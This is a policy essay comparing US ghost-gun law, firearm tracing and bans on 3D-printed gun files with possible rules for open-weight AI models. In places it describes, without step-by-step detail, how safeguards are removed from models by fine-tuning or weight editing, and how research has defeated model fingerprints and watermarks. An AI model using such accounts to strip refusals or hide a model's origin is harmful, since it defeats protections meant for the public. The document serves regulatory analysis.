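A week after the decision, the government was still considering an appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust in Trump* (2026). It normally has 60 days to appeal, which would have run out in mid-October, and it is unclear whether it did so. The government had defended this rule, which suggests it might have appealed, but CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits on "gangster weapons"* (2026) reported in September that the president had personally stopped an appeal in a different gun case.

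A newer case, the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Deare* (2026), could matter more than either outcome. In an opinion published on 19 November, the judges held that the Second Amendment's text covers selling guns as well as owning them. They revived a challenge to the federal requirements that gun dealers hold licences and keep records. If courts struck down those requirements, it would matter much less whether a kit counts as a firearm.

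The vagueness ground matters most for AI law, because any federal rule with penalties must give fair notice, whatever it regulates. O'Connor is a single trial judge whom the U.S. Supreme Court had already overruled once in this dispute, and a higher court may well disagree with him again. But Kavanaugh, who voted to uphold the rule, also found the line unclear, so the complaint does not come only from opponents of gun control.

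### Looking for the receiver in an AI system

A gun frame works as a controlled part because every gun needs one and almost nothing else does. It was also hard to make at home until the kits arrived. No part of an AI system has all of these qualities.

A chip is closer to the milling machine than to the receiver, because it isn't tied to any particular model. The same gaming card can run a video game, a medical assistant and a model with no safeguards. Chips still look the most like a gun part, since they are solid objects that a manufacturer can number, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. But they matter far less for removing safeguards, which needs no specialist hardware, than for training a leading model from scratch, which takes thousands of them.

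The weights are the natural part for the law to control, because nobody can run a model without them, they contain nearly all of the expensive work, and only a limited number of developers produce the base models that others build on. But a law would have to define when one set of weights is the same as another or derives from it, which is difficult. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop changes nearly every number in the file, yet the model behaves much as before. Removing a model's refusals may change the numbers less than compression does, but it changes the behaviour that the law is meant to control.

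A publisher could also release unfinished weights. In 2023 the researchers who built Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, because Meta's licence did not let them redistribute the originals. Anyone who had Meta's weights could add the differences to them and get a working chatbot. The same method would get around a law that covered only complete sets of weights. It is much like selling a pistol frame with the tabs left on, except that a short program finishes the weights.

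Training data is a poor choice for the law to control. Someone who downloads a model never handles the text it was trained on, so the control could affect only the original developer. A person who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards needs only a little data, and can write it or have another model write it. Editing the weights directly takes only some sample requests.

Federal law treats a conversion device as a machine gun even if no one has fitted it to a gun. A law could treat an adapter made to remove refusals in the same way. This would leave base models legal, along with adapters for other uses, such as a hospital's adapter for writing medical notes. But a user can merge an adapter into the weights, leaving no separate part, or edit the weights without making an adapter. A ban would also give makers a reason to change how they describe models without safeguards, and researchers have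 found such models largely through those descriptions.

Despite these problems, the law could reach most modified models only by controlling the weights. That would raise a new form of ATF's question, whether the law should treat a base model with working safeguards as though it were already the model that a user can turn it into.

Gorsuch's argument from ordinary speech would be of little help to a regulator. A pistol kit's purpose is obvious from its box, whereas a base model is already a finished product. The starter gun is a closer match. It too is complete and has an innocent use, and its maker has deliberately added an obstruction that a user can remove in less than an hour. But the Act covers starter guns because Congress named them, and Thomas regarded them as an oddity with no bearing on other objects. A legislature that wanted to cover base models would be wise to name them as well.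 An agency that tried to cover them by reinterpreting an older law would have a weaker case than ATF had.

### Europe's one-third threshold

The European Union regulates some of the people who modify models. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the market. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider, but only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause.

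To make this easier to apply, the Commission chose an indicator based on computing power. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. Modifiers often cannot find out that figure, so the Commission also set fixed substitutes. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is one third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because the Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10²³. A modifier who becomes a provider in this way is responsible only for the modification.

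The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first and kept the option to revise it. The duties on providers began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

Safeguard removal falls a very long way below the line. The usual estimate for training is six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, which is roughly seven or eight million words and more than many such jobs need:

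6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

One third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so this job falls short by a factor of nearly 800,000. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 million. The job also falls short of the lower substitute, one third of 10²³, by a factor of about 8,000. A rented machine with eight data-centre chips could finish it in perhaps half an hour. Somebody who edits the weights directly does no training, so there is almost no compute to count.

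The Commission could not fix this by lowering the threshold. Any figure low enough to catch the person removing safeguards would also catch the hospital, because both jobs can use the same amount of computing. The amount of computing used to change a model does not show what the change was for. The one-third threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms from duties meant for large developers. Since it is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that a modification that used little computing had significantly raised a model's systemic risk, but it would be arguing against its own guidelines.

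### Asking how easily the safeguards come off

Under a "readily removable" test modelled on ATF's, a regulator would ask how much time, skill, money and equipment a person needs to remove a model's safeguards, rather than count operations. This would close the gap in the European approach, because the test would cover removals that take little effort or money. The duty would also fall on the developers who publish base models rather than on the people who modify them.

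Developers would have little doubt about the result of a "readily convertible" test today, because nearly every open-weight model with safeguards would meet it. On ATF's factors, Llama 3.3 is easier to convert than a starter gun, since the Financial Times removed its safeguards with a free tool in less than ten minutes. But the test would then in practice be a rule on all open-weight models, and its supporters would have to justify a rule that broad.

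A second requirement could narrow the law's scope. Gorsuch read the Gun Control Act as covering a kit only if it is a weapon and a buyer can readily make it fire. An industrial tool that drives a projectile with an explosive charge is not a firearm, because it is not a weapon. A law on models could likewise cover only those that have a dangerous capability and safeguards that are easy to remove. This would exclude most small models, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards from small models exposes little dangerous capability. Regulators would then have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough, and the trials of AI help in biology suggest that this is hard to measure.

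ATF's focus on what the seller supplies would not transfer well to open-weight models. It makes sense when the jig comes in the same box as the receiver, but third parties give away the tools for removing safeguards, and those tools work on models from many developers. A developer who publishes no fine-tuning instructions therefore makes its model hardly any safer.

O'Connor's objection would become stronger as safeguards improved. Suppose that removing them from some future model took a specialist two days and $5,000 of rented computing. The developer could not tell from eight factors with no set weights whether that was "readily". An AI regulator could publish a numerical threshold, which ATF did not do. A model would pass if testers using a published list of methods, within a fixed budget of time and computing, could not get it to answer more than a set share of dangerous requests. Open-weight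 models suit this kind of test because every tester can work on an identical copy. A threshold would also help any host that wanted to screen uploads automatically. Schwaar raises the same difficulty about 3D printers, whose makers may have to write software that applies a legal line the courts have not settled.

Gun law has two more protections against unfair surprise that would be easy to copy for AI. A developer could ask for a ruling before releasing a model, as Sotomayor said gun makers can, and lawmakers could limit penalties to people who knew they were breaking the law.

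A fixed number would bring back an older problem, however. Kit makers designed their frames around ATF's earlier comparison with finished ones, and AI developers would have the same incentive to resist only the methods on the list. The list would also become outdated quickly. A pistol frame is about as hard to finish five years after its sale as it was on the day, even if milling machines have become cheaper, but a single free tool released in late 2025 made safeguards easier to remove from many models that people had already downloaded. A model could pass the test in March and fail it in September. If the law judged it by the methods known in March, it would stay lawful after its safeguards had become worthless, while using the methods known in September would make the developer liable for a file that it could no longer recall.

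## Serial numbers, tracing and their equivalents for models

The frame or receiver also carries the serial number that lets police trace a gun to its first retail buyer. Researchers have developed several ways to mark an AI model or recognise a changed copy of one, and some work well. But a match usually identifies the company that trained the model, which is rarely in doubt.

### How a gun trace works

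A trace relies on the serial number and on the records that every licence holder must keep of where each gun came from and who took it away. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes what happens after police submit the details of a recovered gun:

1. Staff at ATF's tracing centre check the description. Police initially misidentify about 30 percent of guns, though staff can correct most of these errors.
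2. Staff search the records ATF already holds, including earlier traces, theft reports and reports of people who bought two or more handguns within five business days.
3. If that finds nothing, they ask the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun, and then ask the wholesaler which shop did. Each business has 24 hours to answer.
4. The shop finds the form that the buyer filled in, and ATF passes the buyer's name to the police.

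The first retail buyer may not be the person who used the gun. He may have sold it privately, which leaves no entry in a dealer's books, or lost it to a thief. Half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 reached police more than three and a half years after the last known sale, leaving plenty of time for them to change hands. The buyer's name is therefore a lead, and detectives still have to ask him what he did with the gun.

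ATF has no list of gun owners to consult, because Congress banned a federal registry in 1986 and later permanently barred ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records. Dealers who close must send their records to ATF, which held about 1.3 billion images of them in June 2025, but staff cannot search the images by name. Even so, records from closed dealers helped complete 53 percent of the traces police requested between 2000 and 2021.

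### How often a trace finds a buyer

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal 2025, according to its *Fact Sheet* for that year. In the same year, 477,401 traces identified a purchaser, according to *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a regulation ATF has proposed. That is roughly 73 percent of the requests, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same guns. ATF reported 84 percent of the 2021 requests as "completed", but it counted a trace as completed once it had confirmed the maker or importer, even if it never found a buyer.

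Some trace requests cannot succeed. Guns made before 1968 often lack the necessary records, and police describe some guns too poorly to trace. The requests also include ghost guns, for which ATF explains that a "trace" only records that police recovered the gun.

The proposed regulation would make older guns harder to trace. Since the 2022 rule, dealers have had to keep sales records for as long as they stay in business. ATF now proposes to let them destroy records after 20 or 30 years, and to destroy its own records from closed dealers after a similar period. In fiscal 2024, about 11 percent of successful traces used records more than 20 years old, and about 6 percent used records more than 30 years old. ATF argues that the need for such records is falling. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) opposes the change because it would remove millions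 of records that police use to trace crime guns.

California keeps a central database of gun sales, but its results are worse than the federal ones. Police there entered 46,288 crime guns with serial numbers in 2025, including guns that were only possessed illegally. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) reports that the state could not confirm an earlier sale or transfer for 62.5 percent of them and could not identify a California dealer for 70.6 percent. Including another 8,877 guns with no serial number raises the share without a confirmed sale or transfer to about 69 percent.

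Many of these guns can be traced. California's finding mainly shows how quickly a system's records become incomplete when things cross its borders. Of the guns that police recovered in California in 2023 and ATF traced to a dealer, 46 percent came from dealers in other states, whose sales the California database does not cover. The state also kept no records of most rifle and shotgun sales before 2014, and a typing error by a dealer or a police officer can prevent a match.

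Traces are also useful when combined. Eighty-six dealers accounted for half of the crime guns that California could link to a dealer in 2025. The state warns that a dealer may rank high because it sells a lot of guns, but such a ranking still helps inspectors choose which dealers to inspect.

### False numbers and guns without one

A criminal can grind off a serial number, though ATF's laboratories can sometimes recover it. A false number can do more damage, because a serial number doesn't prove who put it on the gun. If a home builder engraves an invented number, the trace should fail at the first check or when the supposed manufacturer finds no record. If he copies the number of a real gun of the same type, the trace may lead to that gun's innocent buyer.

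The 2022 rule is meant to bring ghost guns into the record system when they reach a licensed dealer. ATF's *When acquiring unmarked privately made firearms* gives the dealer seven days after taking in an unmarked gun to put a serial number on it, or until the gun is sold if that is sooner. The number starts with digits from the dealer's licence, so a later trace can begin with that dealer. It does not identify the person who made the gun, and the duty does not apply when two people trade a ghost gun privately. In May 2026, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* described the rule as still under legal review. The August ruling against the rule's provisions on kits and unfinished frames appears not to affect the marking duty.

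California went further by requiring owners to get serial numbers for their home-made guns. Since 2018, anyone who makes a gun there has had to apply to the state for a number and pass a background check, and people who already had unmarked guns generally had until January 2019 to apply. By the end of 2023, the state had received applications for 7,784 guns, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California’s Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024). Over the same six years, police recovered 37,064 ghost guns in the state. One company alone had sold more than 200,000 kits to Californians in about six years. Some buyers presumably never finished their kits, but very few of those who did can have registered their guns.

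### Signatures and hashes

Cryptography can prevent the kind of forgery that serial numbers allow. A program reduces a file of weights to a short string called a hash. Two different files have a negligible chance of sharing a hash, even if they differ by only one number. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way.

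A signature lets a hospital check that it has downloaded the genuine model. It does very little about safeguard removal, because a modified model no longer matches the signature, and the modifier can upload the new file unsigned or sign it with their own key. A serial number stays on a gun's frame when the owner changes the barrel, but a model's hash stops matching after any change to the file, even compression.

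A host that has deleted a modified model can still use its hash to block people from uploading the same file again. That would stop careless re-uploads, but anyone who compresses the model slightly differently gets a file with a new hash.

### Fingerprints planted in the weights

A developer who wants a mark that survives changes can train it into the model. The developer teaches the model to give unusual answers to a secret list of odd prompts, then checks a suspect model by sending it the same prompts. With five prompts, if an unrelated model had a 1 percent chance of giving each answer and the answers were independent, its chance of giving all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The check works even if the developer can reach the suspect model only through an app.

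Each check reveals some of the secret prompts to whoever runs the suspect model, so a developer needs many of them. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without making it less useful. The fingerprints remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

Someone trying to hide a model's origin is harder to catch. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and got past the ownership check in all ten, while keeping the models useful to ordinary users. The attacks worked partly because whoever runs a model controls what it returns, and can suppress or alter answers that look planted.

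People who remove safeguards may not bother to hide which model they modified. They usually put the base model's name in the title of the upload, because it attracts downloads. Fingerprints are more useful against a company that secretly builds its service on somebody else's model.

### Testing for common descent

Other researchers look for signs of shared origin in models that nobody marked. Training starts from random weights, so two models that started separately should have no detailed similarities in their weights. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and keeps most of their structure.

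Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The units inside a network can trade places without changing what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. The researchers could therefore shuffle one model's units many times and measure how closely each shuffled version resembled the second model. If the models are unrelated, the original order should look no more similar than the shuffled ones. With *T* shuffles, of which *k* match the second model at least as well as the original order does, the probability of a result this strong by chance is:

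p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well, the p-value is 0.001. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including those with heavily fine-tuned models. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling a model's units before publishing it, so the researchers built a second test that first works out which units correspond. The second test resists such shuffling but does not give an exact error rate.

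Both tests need the weights, but *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that needs only the models' answers. It checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those it flagged as descendants were correctly identified, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. Those rates are good enough to help a host choose which uploads to examine, but too low to justify punishing anyone on a match alone. A larger share of the flags would be false if the host screened a collection in which descendants were rare.

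A developer that kept a record of the order of its training data has a stronger test of whether another model derives from its own. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuning does not erase the pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this pattern to test more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, the probability of a match that strong occurring by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

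Descent tests probably work best of these methods after safeguards are removed, because a modifier would have to redo much of the training to erase the resemblance to the original model. They could fill many of the gaps that Wei and colleagues found in Hugging Face's records of which models derive from which. But tests that compare weights would miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, since the two share no weights. A match also does not identify who made the changes.

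### Watermarks in what a model produces

Police investigating a fraud or a faked image may see only a model's output. A watermark is a hidden pattern in that output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the software nudges the model towards those words. A detector with access to the rule then counts the favoured words. If the rule favours half the vocabulary, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured words. A passage with 140 would arise by chance less than once in 50 million times. In a 20-word passage, the same proportion (14 favoured words) would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so short messages are hard to judge.

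The nudging happens in the software that runs the model. A company can enforce it for a closed model, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave it out. Developers could train the nudging into the weights instead. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested existing attempts in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and found that the watermarks did not survive common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging with another model.

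Image models have the same weakness. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark built into the part of the model that draws the final picture. The researchers could use it to identify more than 90 percent of images after cropping away nine tenths of each, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that fine-tuning could remove the watermark while keeping image quality similar.

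### Where a match leads

Suppose police seize a laptop and find a model on it that never refuses a request. A descent test shows that the model came from Llama 3.3. The police now know that Meta trained the original, which anybody could have downloaded. The test did not help them find the user, and they still do not know who removed the safeguards or where the laptop's owner got the file.

A gun trace is useful because each serial number belongs to one gun, and a dealer recorded who bought it. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model, much as a logo on a gun identifies only its maker. That gives a detective little help in finding who used a particular copy, but it can still help regulators learn which base models people strip of safeguards most often, or whether a developer's new safeguards last.

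### Registering the people who download

A record of who downloads a model would be closer to the form a gun buyer fills in. Some developers already keep one. To download Llama from Meta's page on Hugging Face, a user must log in, give a name, date of birth and country, and accept the licence. But nobody checks those details the way a gun dealer checks identification, and other accounts have re-uploaded Llama models without the form.

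Checking the identities of people who download models, as some governments have considered for cloud computing customers, would deal with false names but would not connect a particular copy to a particular person. People download the most popular models millions of times a month, and a list of their names would not help trace a copy if they all received the same file. To make copies traceable, the developer would have to plant a different fingerprint in each one, which would make distribution more expensive. Two people could also compare their copies to find and remove the fingerprints.

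Even if the marks survived, they could not show who held later copies of a model. In early 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. A unique mark on each researcher's copy might have identified the first person to leak the weights, but not the thousands who downloaded them, because their copies would all have had the same mark. A gun can have only one owner at a time, so a first buyer who sold it can at least tell police who bought it.

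California's serial number applications suggest that the people of most concern would be the least likely to register. Researchers and clinics would register and have their downloads recorded, while a person planning a crime could use an unregistered copy. Registration makes more sense for a model that a developer shares with a few dozen vetted laboratories, though such a model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. A unique fingerprint in each laboratory's copy could identify the source of a leak, and the threat of exposure might prevent one.

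### California's rule on disclosure marks

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) already deals with people who remove a built-in protection from an AI model. The protection is a label showing that AI made an image, video or audio clip. The Act was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in 2025 the California Legislature passed AB 853, which moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added later duties for other businesses.

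The Act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these providers must now put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and a unique identifier for the content. Like a fingerprint, it leads to the company, and it does not name the user. The Act also restricts the personal data that providers may keep when people use the detection tool.

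A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Public enforcers can seek a court order and legal costs against a licensee who keeps using the system after the licence is revoked, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

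This arrangement suits a business customer with a contract and an address. A developer of an open-weight image model also grants a licence to everyone who downloads it, but usually doesn't know who they are or what they have changed. Revoking the licence ends a person's permission to use the file but does not remove the file from their machine. Some developers release models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright permission as irrevocable and has no condition about disclosure marks.

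An amendment, SB 1000, would settle part of this in the developers' favour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, explains that providers would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee. They would have 72 hours to do so instead of 96, but would not have to monitor or investigate what licensees do. A developer would therefore have no duty to act when the person who modified the model is anonymous. The bill would also drop the million-user threshold and so cover many smaller developers. It was still pending when the Act took effect in August.

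The rule for hosts may matter more for open-weight models. From 1 January 2027, a website that makes generative AI systems available may not knowingly offer one that fails to include the hidden disclosure. A host could test an image model by generating a few pictures and running them through the developer's detection tool, which is much easier than testing whether a language model will help with a crime. But hosts have a reason not to test, because the rule applies only if they know that a system fails to include the disclosure. A model can also pass the host's test because the accompanying software adds the mark, then produce unmarked images when a user runs the weights with different software.

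The Act also leaves out most of the models in this comparison. It does not cover text, so removing the refusals from a language model does not affect whether its developer complies. An image model that will draw anything still complies if it labels the result. Even the duty on hosts may be hard to enforce, because neither Morgan Lewis nor TechInformed lists hosts among the businesses that face the $5,000 penalty.

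## Banning the files and the free-speech objection

Marking and record-keeping rules still allow design files to circulate. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give most people the design files for a 3D-printed gun, and other states have since passed similar laws. These laws are the closest thing in gun law to a ban on publishing model weights, because both restrict a file that anyone can copy at almost no cost. Unlike the kit rules, they face a First Amendment objection, because publishing a file may count as speech.

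### The first fight over Defense Distributed's files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department told the company to take it down. By then copies had reached file-sharing sites that the department could not easily control. The Cato Institute explains in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State* that the department considered posting the files a form of exporting arms information because foreigners could download them.

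The company sued in 2015 and asked the courts to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The trial judge refused, a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit agreed, and the full court voted nine to five not to rehear the case. The Supreme Court also declined to hear it, so no appeals court had decided whether the files were speech.

The government then settled. Blackman's *Defense Distributed Litigation* lists a State Department letter of 27 July 2018 that approved the release of certain files. Four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release at the request of several states, but the company had already put the files back online. The Commerce Department has handled the matter since May 2021. Its export rules require a licence to post files ready to feed into a printer or mill to make a frame or receiver.

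Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, say that millions of downloads followed the company's releases of 2012–13 and 2018. They are the publisher's lawyers, and a download count does not show how many people kept the files or printed anything. Even so, if people kept only a small fraction of those downloads, the designs could no longer be withdrawn from circulation.

A ban that comes too late to stop one design from spreading may still limit the spread of later ones. The first printed guns worked badly, and anyone who wants a better one needs newer files. Modified AI models become outdated even faster, so a ban that failed to remove last year's models could still slow the spread of this year's if it took effect before people had copied the new ones widely.

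### What the states ban, and who may still have the files

Days before the 2018 release, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws and, according to Blackman and Flores, urged the company's internet providers to drop it. The company took the files off its website but spent the autumn mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

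That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital models or similar instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The ban covers distribution to anyone in New Jersey except registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and "distribute" includes displaying, advertising and offering a file. The statute applies wherever the publisher is, as Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, so a company with a server in Texas or overseas can break it. Defense Distributed has published online again since 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

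At the start of 2026 New Jersey also banned unlicensed people from possessing the files, according to Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch*. Washington and New York passed their own laws the same year. The definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026) covers code for both printers and computer-controlled milling machines, and files for both finished and unfinished frames. PolicyRisk's *Washington HB 2320* summarizes the bill's exemptions and penalties, and the police chiefs' bulletin *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters (the “Glock Ban”)* does the same for New York's law.

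| State | What it bans | Who may still receive the files | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Distribution since 2018, possession since 2026 | Registered or licensed gun manufacturers | Distribution is a second-degree crime |
| Washington | Sharing and possession | Federally licensed manufacturers, and dealers licensed only for repairs | $500 civil infraction for a first offence, rising to criminal charges |
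| New York | Knowing transfer, and possession with intent to make or share illegally | People with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, plus several exceptions | Class A misdemeanour |

California and Delaware have also acted against the files, Everytown Law notes in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026).

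Opponents have mostly attacked these laws for their breadth. NRA-ILA (2026), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, objects that Washington's law covers code that private individuals merely possess. While New York's bill was pending, EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that it could apply to a journalist reporting on printed guns, a researcher studying them, or an artist using the parts in a new work. That version made the offences felonies, but the legislature reduced them to misdemeanours. The final version punishes possession only when the person intends to make something illegal or to pass the code to someone who is not allowed to have it.

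The exemptions would be difficult to copy for AI. States already licensed gunmakers and gunsmiths, so lawmakers could exempt licence holders. Hospitals, interpretability researchers and companies testing their own defences have good reasons to want model weights, but no equivalent licence exists for them. A legislature would have to set up a licensing system before it could exempt anyone from a ban. New York's intent requirement would be easier to adapt, because it spares people who hold a file for lawful reasons without making them apply for anything. But a ban with that requirement would miss a publisher who supplies everyone without asking why they want the file, unless it restricted transfers as broadly as New York's does.

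### The Third Circuit's ruling

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation began their challenge to New Jersey in a Texas court in July 2018. A Texas judge moved the case to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit held that he should not have moved it and had him ask for it back, but the New Jersey court refused to return it. The appeal therefore went to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey. On 12 February 2026, a unanimous panel upheld the refusal and the dismissal of the whole case, in an opinion by Judge Krause (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026).

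Two of the claims failed quickly. The challengers could not bring a Second Amendment claim because they had not alleged that the law stopped any of them from printing a gun. They also argued that the law was too vague, because a file that one programmer can use to make a gun may be useless to another. Krause replied that the statute covers files based on what they can do, regardless of the user's skill. A jury can decide that as a question of fact, even in close cases. A law on AI models would probably survive a vagueness challenge more easily with a similar test than with a list of unweighted factors like the one a Texas judge rejected in August.

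The free-speech claim raised a question that the Third Circuit had never decided. In such cases, courts first ask whether the First Amendment covers the activity and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment covers all computer code.

Krause disagreed, holding that the First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Code is written in a language and can carry ideas, but it also makes machines do things. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank may be the best way to teach somebody how to do it, but that does not make the robbery speech. If every program counted as expression, laws against spreading ransomware would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

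She also compared the files with navigational charts. In an older case, the Ninth Circuit had treated a book about mushrooms as pure expression but likened aeronautical charts to a compass. A chart conveys information, but pilots use it as a tool.

To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court in the Third Circuit must now look at:

- its technical form, such as source code that people can read or object code meant for machines
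- how the person who writes or uses it interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause gave the factors no weights and did not apply them to gun files, because the challengers had not supplied the necessary facts. Their complaint listed file formats without identifying which held designs and which of those could go straight into a printer. Some of the files were plain text about federal gun laws, which New Jersey does not restrict. Others were files "concerning" the Liberator, which might have held anything from its blueprints to its history. The challengers said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but they did not explain what any particular file expressed. They declined the trial judge's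 offer to let them add this information.

### What the ruling left open

Everytown Law, whose lawyers supported New Jersey in the case, argues that the court's logic "fully applies" to code for printing guns. That may be right, but the court did not rule on it. Krause wrote that she had no occasion to consider the properties of the design files, and she did not decide whether New Jersey could justify its law if the First Amendment covered them.

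The challengers make the opposite criticism. The Second Amendment Foundation says in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the company had described what it did and that the judges had evaded the question. But the judges had told the company what was missing. The company presumably stood by its complaint because it wanted a ruling that covers all code, which it could not get by proving that its own files were unusually expressive.

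Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida called its approach persuasive in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, adopted the five factors and denied temporary relief because the filings lacked the necessary facts.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Programmers had relied for 25 years on three cases that people often sum up as "code is speech". Krause reread the cases and found that they have less in common than that phrase suggests.

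In *Bernstein* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without first getting a government licence. The Ninth Circuit held that his source code was expressive, partly because cryptographers used code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. It did not rule on object code, the version that runs on a machine. The court later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but it never issued a new one, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

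The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger* (2000), which concerned another professor and the same regulations. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. On this view, the First Amendment covers source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas, whether or not anyone is doing so in the case at hand. Krause rejected the comparison, writing that playing music is always expressive and that a score cannot carry out a practical task simply by being written.

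*Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covers both source and object code when programmers use it to communicate with each other, but not a programmer's commands to a computer. It then upheld the ban on distributing the program because Congress was targeting what the program did rather than anything it expressed.

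In *Corley*, the publisher won on whether the First Amendment covers code but still lost the case. The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. The Sixth Circuit chose the same standard in *Junger* but sent the case back without deciding whether the regulations met it. The Third Circuit's test matters most because it can end a case before the government has to offer any evidence.

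### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026, Defense Distributed and the foundation asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores present two questions, one about which court should have heard the case and one about code. They argue that courts should first treat code as speech, and consider what it does only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. Judges already handle threats and incitement this way, treating them as speech despite their practical effects and then asking when the government may punish them. In their view, the Third Circuit treated code's function as a reason not to ask whether New Jersey's law was justified.

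They add that a gun file does not run by itself, and that a person needs other software, a printer, materials and some judgment to turn it into a gun. They also warn that, under the five factors, people who work with unfamiliar technology must supply expert-level detail before they can gather evidence. They note that the Supreme Court has refused to deny films, the internet or video games First Amendment protection just for being new.

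The argument about order is strong, since a judge who decides coverage by looking at function can miss what a file also communicates. But the question in the petition is about "communicative" code, and the complaint failed to establish that these files communicate anything. The lawyers also cite a later decision from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, as part of a consensus, though the government had conceded the point there. If the case returned to Texas, *Junger* would not be binding, because the Sixth Circuit does not cover Texas.

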